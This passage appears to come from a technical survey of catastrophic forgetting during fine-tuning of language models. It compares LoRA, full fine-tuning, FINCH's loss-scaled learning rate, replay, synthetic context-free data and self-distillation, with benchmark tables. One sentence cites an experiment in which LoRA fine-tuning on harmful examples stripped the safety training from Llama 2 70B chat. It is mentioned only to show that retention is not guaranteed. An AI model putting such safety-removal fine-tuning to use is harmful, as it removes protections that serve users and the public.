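Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, plotted trade-off curves over training length. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or question-answer sets. They measured learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting with the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their published scores allow comparisons at equal learning for programming and at equal retention for mathematics.

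| Training data | Method | Length | New task | Old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | Full fine-tuning | 8 passes | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Raw Python code | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics questions | Full fine-tuning | 2 passes | 64.1 | 59.9 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 passes | 62.5 | 59.9 |
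| Mathematical web pages | Full fine-tuning | 20 billion tokens | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 20.2 | 61.6 |

On programming questions, LoRA reached the same skill as full fine-tuning and retained 18.5 points more. On mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning learned nine points more than LoRA for the same retention. The 1.6-point gap on mathematics questions is about the size of the random error on a test of 1,319 questions. Biderman and colleagues cautiously conclude that LoRA can be preferable for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

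Their tables also show that longer training can remove the trade-off by making a model worse at both new and old tasks. On mathematics questions, full fine-tuning peaked at 64.2% after four passes and fell to 59.9% after 16, while its score on the old benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. Lower ranks often learned much less and retained only slightly more. On programming questions, rank 16 reached 35.8% after four passes, 14 points below rank 256, and scored only two points higher on the old benchmarks.

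One weakness is that each curve covers different training lengths at only one learning rate, chosen for the best score on the new task. In the medical tests by Lin and colleagues, a lower rate greatly improved retention and only slightly reduced learning, and a lower rate for full fine-tuning might also narrow the gap on programming.

Later work has qualified the 2024 finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so the advantage is not just a side effect of learning less. But in a sweep of learning rates on a small language model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at the high end. Those runs had many "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that are unlike any in the base model's. This matters in practice because Biderman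 and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate at which LoRA trains stably, about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

Other methods for reducing forgetting have since built on LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still forgets substantially, and added a penalty on the parameter changes that matter most to the base model. The penalty cut forgetting by about four points. A stronger penalty cut it further, but the model learned less, or more slowly. The method identifies which changes matter by using data that stands in for the old tasks, and broader stand-in data gave better protection.

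### Larger models lose plasticity later

Long training can reduce a model's ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, studied it in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. At intervals the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model at every test.

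At first, practice on other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese. Later the benefit shrank and then reversed. The next table gives the number of language blocks before learning began to deteriorate.

| Parameters | Blocks before deterioration began |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 |
| 12 million | 6 |
| 27 million | 16 |
| 39 million | 18 |
| 53 million | 54 |
| 83 million | 54 |
| 106 million | 62 |
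| 314 million | 118 |

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fit these points with a power law, in which the onset grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.83. In this fit, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, so the returns to size diminish. With only eight points, the exponent is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.10, so an exponent of 1, which would mean no diminishing returns, is only 1.7 standard errors away.

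The effect is also small at first. The onset is the point where learning stops improving, and a model can stay better than it was after the first cycle long after that point. The 27-million-parameter model began to deteriorate after about 80 billion tokens but did not fall below its first-cycle performance until 320 billion. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages are not the only cause. Possible signs of the decline inside the networks, such as growing parameters, nearly inactive units and attention heads that had stopped discriminating between tokens, each appeared in some models, but none tracked the decline reliably.

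Loss of plasticity differs from the slow learning that FLOW causes. It builds up unintentionally over long training and persists under standard fine-tuning, whereas FLOW's slowness comes from its sample weights, and the same base model learns hard examples at full speed without them. A practitioner whose protected model learns badly can therefore find the cause by fine-tuning the base model again without protection. If that run learns well, the protection was responsible; otherwise, removing it won't help much.

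### Above eight billion parameters

The power law predicts that a model with 1 billion parameters would start losing plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with 2025 work by Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-parameter models fine-tuned less well after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained for that long. The match is encouraging, though the 7-billion-parameter model is 22 times larger than any in the fit. For 32 billion parameters, a hundred times the largest size tested, the formula gives roughly 32 trillion tokens.

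There is little evidence on forgetting at this scale. The FLOW, WiSE-FT and LoRA curves above all come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Biderman and colleagues left the effect of size to future work. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of size only up to 8 billion parameters. Diao and colleagues tested FLOW on models with 9 and 32 billion parameters and found a modest reduction in forgetting, but one result per model is too few to plot a trade-off curve.

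Kalajdzievski cites earlier work in which larger models forgot more, and suggests that this is mainly because they fit the new data better. If he is right, larger models would move further along a similar curve and would not need a different kind of protection. His own experiments can't test this because they use a single 7-billion-parameter model and vary how many of its parameters are trained. He also cites a 2023 experiment in which LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples effectively removed the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Training meant to erase an ability is an extreme case, but it shows that neither size nor LoRA guarantees retention.

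## Tests of protection that leaves hard examples at full weight

FLOW and the token-weighting methods lower accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. This may be because protecting old abilities always limits new learning, or because these methods give less weight to the examples that teach the new skill. A fair test has to protect old abilities while keeping every new example at full weight. If the model learns as much as in standard fine-tuning and forgets much less, the drop in accuracy was avoidable, at least on that task. Prashant and colleagues designed FINCH to protect old abilities this way by changing only the learning rate. Other teams add text that stands in for the old training data, or train the model on its own answers.

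### How FINCH sets the learning rate

1. Compute the loss on the current batch and update a running average, which is 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new loss.
2. Divide a base rate by the square root of that average.
3. If the result is above 0.00005, use 0.00005 instead.
4. Take an ordinary training step at that rate, with every example in the batch counting equally.

$$\bar{\mathcal L}_i = 0.9\,\bar{\mathcal L}_{i-1} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{B_i}, \qquad \eta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{\mathcal L}_i + \varepsilon}},\; 0.00005\right)$$

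The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The square root comes from the bound on forgetting per step, whose leading term is the learning rate times the square root of the batch loss. Prashant and colleagues tune only one of the schedule's constants, the base rate, and keep the 90% and the cap the same in every experiment.

With a base learning rate of 0.00001, FINCH uses a rate of 0.000005 at an average loss of 4, 0.00001 at a loss of 1, and 0.00002 at a loss of 0.25. The cap applies once the loss falls below 0.04. The usual schedule for fine-tuning language models does nearly the opposite. It raises the rate briefly and then lowers it towards zero, so its largest steps come early, when the loss is highest.

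The running average makes FINCH slow to react. If the average is 1 and a single batch has a loss of 4, the average rises only to 1.3 and the rate drops by 12% rather than by half. The schedule therefore depends mostly on how far training has progressed and only a little on the difficulty of any one batch.

### Results in six settings

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on the invented biographies, chemistry questions and Galician instructions from the benchmark comparisons. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, with the average change on four old benchmarks in brackets. The middle column is a control that used standard fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

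| Setting | Standard fine-tuning | Low learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| Biographies, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
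| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

FINCH learns as much as standard fine-tuning in every setting. Its largest lead, 2.5 points on Qwen chemistry, is only three questions if the test has 120, so these results don't show that it learns more. With FINCH, a model can gain about 30 points on questions about invented authors, as much as with standard fine-tuning, and lose little on the old benchmarks. On Qwen chemistry, FLOW learned six points less and forgot eight points.

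Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduces forgetting by 93%. They add up the bracketed changes with their signs, which gives a loss of 61.9 points for standard fine-tuning and 3.9 for FINCH. Gains cancel losses in this sum, so the improvement on Llama chemistry offsets part of the drop on Galician. Counting only the four settings in which FINCH's average fell gives a loss of 5.7 points, a 91% reduction. Counting every drop on every benchmark and no gains gives an 89% reduction.

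Some of those single drops are not trivial. Qwen lost 5.1 points on MMLU after training on Galician and 4.4 on IFEval after training on chemistry. In the Llama runs on Galician, nearly all the IFEval changes are multiples of about 4.2 points, as they would be if the test had only 24 prompts, so FINCH's unchanged IFEval score there is weak evidence of protection. Without IFEval, FINCH's average drop in those runs is 0.6 points, compared with 5.7 for standard fine-tuning.

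### Low rates and tighter clipping

A low learning rate also shortens the steps, but it did not do as well as FINCH, so short steps alone don't explain these results. For the control in the table, Prashant and colleagues used the highest rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation benchmarks, which makes this close to a comparison at equal retention, the kind that trade-off curves allow. FINCH learned more in all six settings, by 4.5 to 14.8 points in five of them and by 17.5 points on the Qwen biographies, where the low rate kept only about 40% of the learning.

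The comparison depends on how fine the sweep was. It had six rates, some of them a factor of two apart, so with a rate slightly above the chosen one, the model might have learned a good deal more and forgotten only a little more.

The other control was tighter gradient clipping. Lowering the cap slightly barely changed either score. With a cap of 0.001 instead of 1, Qwen scored 71.8 on the biographies but still lost 7.1 points on the old benchmarks. At 0.0001, it scored 58.5, five points above the base model, and lost 4.6. Llama did better with a cap of 0.001, which kept 83% of its learning and cut its forgetting from 9.0 points to 3.6. FLOW did worse on both measures. A cap of 0.0001 nearly eliminated Llama's forgetting but also removed two thirds of its learning.

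Neither control follows FINCH's pattern of short steps early and long ones late. Prashant and colleagues also did not test a schedule that rises at a preset pace regardless of the loss. That test would show whether the loss signal matters or only the short early steps do. All the FINCH results come from the team that invented it, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.

### Does FINCH leave the objective unchanged?

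Prashant and colleagues describe FINCH as leaving the training objective as it is. In plain gradient descent that needs a qualification, because halving a batch's step has the same effect as halving the loss of every example in the batch. Suppose the current batch alone set the rate, with no running average and no cap. The step would then be

$$\eta_{\text{base}}\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal L_B}{\sqrt{\mathcal L_B}} = 2\,\eta_{\text{base}}\,\nabla\sqrt{\mathcal L_B}\,,$$

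which is ordinary descent at a constant rate on the square root of the batch loss. A batch with a loss of 4 would count a quarter as much as a batch with a loss of 0.25. That is a mild form of down-weighting. FLOW at a temperature of 1 would make two examples with those losses differ by a factor of more than 40.

In practice the difference between batches is even smaller, because a random batch of 16 or 32 examples usually has a loss close to the overall average, and the running average smooths out most of the remaining variation. The relative weights within a batch don't change, so hard tokens still affect the model more.

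In the earlier example of the new drug, FLOW gives the rare drug examples almost no weight because their loss is 2, while the loss on routine questions is near 0.2. With FINCH, one such example in a batch of 32 raises the batch loss to 0.26 and the running average to 0.206, so the learning rate falls by 1.4% and the model learns about the drug at almost full speed.

By the same arithmetic, FINCH's learning rate is more than twice the base rate when the average loss is 0.2, so the model takes large steps when a rare hard example arrives. If that example's answer is mistyped, FINCH does nothing to limit the harm. Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on tasks where many of the important tokens are hard, so their results don't show how it behaves when hard examples are rare or wrong.

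The experiments also use AdamW, which rescales gradients and combines each batch's gradient with those of recent batches. Under AdamW, reducing an example's loss weight is not equivalent to reducing the learning rate, and FINCH's factor scales the combined update. The claim that FINCH leaves the objective unchanged is therefore closer to true in the experiments than in the theory.

### Replaying text that resembles the old data

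Replay also keeps the new examples at full weight. Riemer and colleagues mix random passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, into the fine-tuning data. They add a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' output probabilities on the new task's inputs, and a coefficient β sets its strength.

They used LoRA to fine-tune instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of each of five tasks: simplifying text, replying with empathy, guessing the question behind an answer, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They measured learning as the gain in BERTScore, which rates how closely a generated answer matches the reference in meaning, and forgetting as the drop on six general benchmarks. All the models started with a BERTScore near 81. The figures below are averages over the four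 models, five tasks and seven random seeds.

| Method | Gain on new task | Points lost on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning with LoRA | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| One replay passage per new example | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Penalty, β = 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| One replay passage, β = 0.001 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Three replay passages, β = 0.001 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
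| One replay passage, β = 0.01 | 1.5 | −0.1 |

Replay with a weak penalty removed more than 80% of the forgetting without reducing the gain. Seven replay passages per example did no better than three.

Forgetting under standard fine-tuning rose steadily with model size, from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest, which helps fill a gap in the evidence on size. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.4 on the old benchmarks, slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score before any fine-tuning. Replay and the weak penalty reduced the largest model's loss to between 3.3 and 5.3 points, depending on the amount of replay.

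The penalty holds back learning on hard examples more than replay does. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 adds about 3.8 to the KL divergence, while raising one from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 0.07. A strong penalty therefore limits learning most on hard tokens, which may be why the gain nearly vanished at β = 0.1. The five tasks test this poorly because they mostly involve familiar kinds of writing and contain few new facts. A gain of 2.5 points on a score of 81 is also too small to show much about what a method failed to teach.

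This kind of replay requires a suitable public collection. Replaying one passage per example doubles the computation, and replaying three quadruples it. The penalty needs an extra pass through the base model, but with LoRA it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory.

### Generating a stand-in for the old data

A model can also generate its own replay text. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) give the base model only the start-of-text token, let it continue, and add the output to the fine-tuning data. Unlike FLOW, which Sanghavi also helped invent, this method keeps the new examples at full weight.

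The justification is a short piece of algebra. Let *p*_base(*x*) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole text *x*, and *p*_θ(*x*) the probability under the model in training. The divergence between the two models is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{base}}(x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[\ln p_\theta(x)\big].$$

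Training doesn't affect the first term. The second is the ordinary loss on text sampled from the base model, so lowering it pulls the new model towards the base model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and the generated text exerts no pull on average until the new model drifts.

In their first experiment, Bansal and Sanghavi trained OLMo-1B on the MetaMathQA solutions. They chose this model because its original training data is public, which let them compare generated text with replay of the real data. Before this training, the model could solve only 1.6% of GSM8K's problems, so school mathematics was hard for it. The benchmarks for its old abilities were common-sense questions, MMLU, BigBench Hard and AGIEval.

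| Method | GSM8K | Average on old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.6 | 29.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 29.5 | 23.6 |
| Generated text, 10% of the new data | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Generated text, 50% | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Generated text, 100% | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| Generated text, 200% | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Real pretraining text, 100% | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| L2 penalty | 28.4 | 27.3 |
| LoRA | 20.2 | 28.2 |

With half as much generated text as new data, the model kept all of its new skill and recovered almost 80% of what standard fine-tuning had lost. With 10% as much, it still recovered about two thirds. Every run had the same number of training steps, so more generated text meant fewer passes through the mathematics data, which probably explains why GSM8K scores fell at 100% and 200%.

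The poor result for real pretraining text is surprising, since replay is the standard researchers use to judge the other methods. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that noise in the original data caused it. The old-benchmark average is also a coarse measure here, because the base model's 24% on MMLU is about what guessing among four options would give, and most of the recovery comes from BigBench Hard.

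Their second experiment fine-tuned a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 32,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. Standard fine-tuning raised its average on medical tests from 41.6% to 48.1%, and adding generated text raised it to 52.5%, so in this case protection improved the new skill. Standard fine-tuning also cut the number of times the model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered from 4.9 to 2.4 per answer, compared with 4.2 when generated text was added. Bansal and Sanghavi argue that this habit helps on the medical questions. The effect on old abilities was uneven. On AIME mathematics, the model lost nine points with standard fine-tuning but gained nearly seven with generated text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it lost 5.6 points with standard fine-tuning, and most of that loss remained with generated text.

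Riemer and colleagues tried a similar approach and found that the text their models generated was too uniform to make a meaningful difference. Their results may differ because Bansal and Sanghavi used about 40,000 generated texts even at the 10% level, while Riemer and colleagues had only 1,000 new examples per task. The method needs no outside data, but the model must generate the texts one token at a time, and Bansal and Sanghavi do not report how long this takes.

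### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the new examples differently, in a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

1. The model, acting as the student, reads a question from the new data and writes its own answer.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model, acting as the teacher, reads the same question together with the reference answer.
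3. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The reference answer affects the student only through the teacher, so the model trains on text in its own style. This removes much of the difficulty caused by someone else's phrasing, while the student can still learn the content. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three skills, with the average change on six old benchmarks in brackets.

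| Skill | Base model | Standard fine-tuning | DFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 (−12.1) | 54.8 (−5.3) | 70.2 (−1.0) |
| Calling software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 (−9.5) | 64.2 (−4.7) | 70.6 (−0.1) |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 (−5.3) | 36.2 (−1.5) | 40.2 (−0.1) |

Training the model after standard fine-tuning to match the base model's predictions on general prompts also worked in part. On chemistry, this repair cut the drop in old-benchmark scores from 12.1 points to 5.3, while the score on the new task fell only from 66.2 to 66.0.

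SDFT also taught the model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues generated questions from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, and the model could answer none of them beforehand. SDFT got 89% of the answers fully right, compared with 80% for standard fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. The teacher's prompt included both the article and the answer, and with the article alone the score fell to 75%. Shenfeld and colleagues report old-benchmark scores for the three skills but not for this test.

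SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of standard fine-tuning, because the student must generate a new answer for every example. It also requires a model that is good at learning from its prompt. On chemistry, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did worse with SDFT than with standard fine-tuning, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions did four and seven points better, respectively.

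### Where the model rarely finds the right answer

SDFT has difficulty with hard tasks. If a solution needs three steps and the student takes each with 1% probability, it completes all three about once in a million attempts. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, analyse this in a simplified model where reasoning is a walk between states. They prove that self-distillation updates only the steps in the teacher's hint, whereas standard fine-tuning also overwrites routine steps that other tasks use. But they assume that the base model already gives every essential step some small probability, and the progress they can guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of reasoning stages.

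The choice of loss also affects how much the student learns from words it considers unlikely. Suppose the student gives the right word a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.95. Forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, pushes the word's score up by 0.95. Reverse KL divergence weights by the student's probability instead and pushes the score up by only about 0.01. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best. Reverse KL would have the same problem as DFT, which also learns very slowly from tokens the model considers unlikely.

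Independent tests of SDFT have been less favourable than the original ones. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) compared it with standard fine-tuning on four tasks and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. SDFT scored lower in 14 of the 16 combinations, and it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's tool-use score from 52.6% before training to 35.1%. It did protect old abilities better than standard fine-tuning after tool-use training on three of the four models. The models started near zero on questions about news from after their training, and their accuracy with SDFT stayed below 11%.

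That last result is hard to reconcile with the 89% on natural disasters. The difference may arise because the teacher in the disaster test was given the whole article, while the teacher in Zhu and colleagues' description is given only the reference answer. They also point out that the student's early answers on unfamiliar topics are often wrong, and a teacher's comments on a wrong answer may guide the student poorly.

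Their own method keeps the teacher but applies it to the reference answer instead of the student's, so every hard token in the reference stays in the training data. It beat standard fine-tuning on average for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.8 points, but after tool-use training it retained at most 0.8 points more than standard fine-tuning on the old benchmarks. In these tests, training on the student's own text seems to have caused much of SDFT's protection and much of its difficulty in learning.

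Some of SDFT's original lead may also come from a weak baseline. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisits four other papers that report gains from training on a model's own answers. Better tuning and filtered training data raised the standard fine-tuning scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Shenfeld and colleagues did tune their baseline, over three learning rates, but SDFT's leads of 4 to 7.4 points are about the same size as those improvements. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined two methods closely related to SDFT and found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems.

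*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study of the method, examines its parts separately. The 1,200 training runs used Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the original tests. They varied the source of the training answers, how quickly the teacher follows the student, and which KL divergence measures the gap between them. Standard fine-tuning learned the most on most tasks but also forgot more. At the same level of learning, most self-distillation settings kept more of the old abilities than standard fine-tuning did, but they did not match its best scores.

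Two of the five tasks, base-nine arithmetic and grid directions with the compass turned 90 degrees, contradict what the model already knows. Before training, both models scored below 2% with the turned compass and 20–26% with the ordinary one. On these two tasks, the model learned much more from training answers written by the teacher than from those written by the student, with almost no extra forgetting. The choice mattered far less on the ordinary tasks, where the student's answers were often usable.
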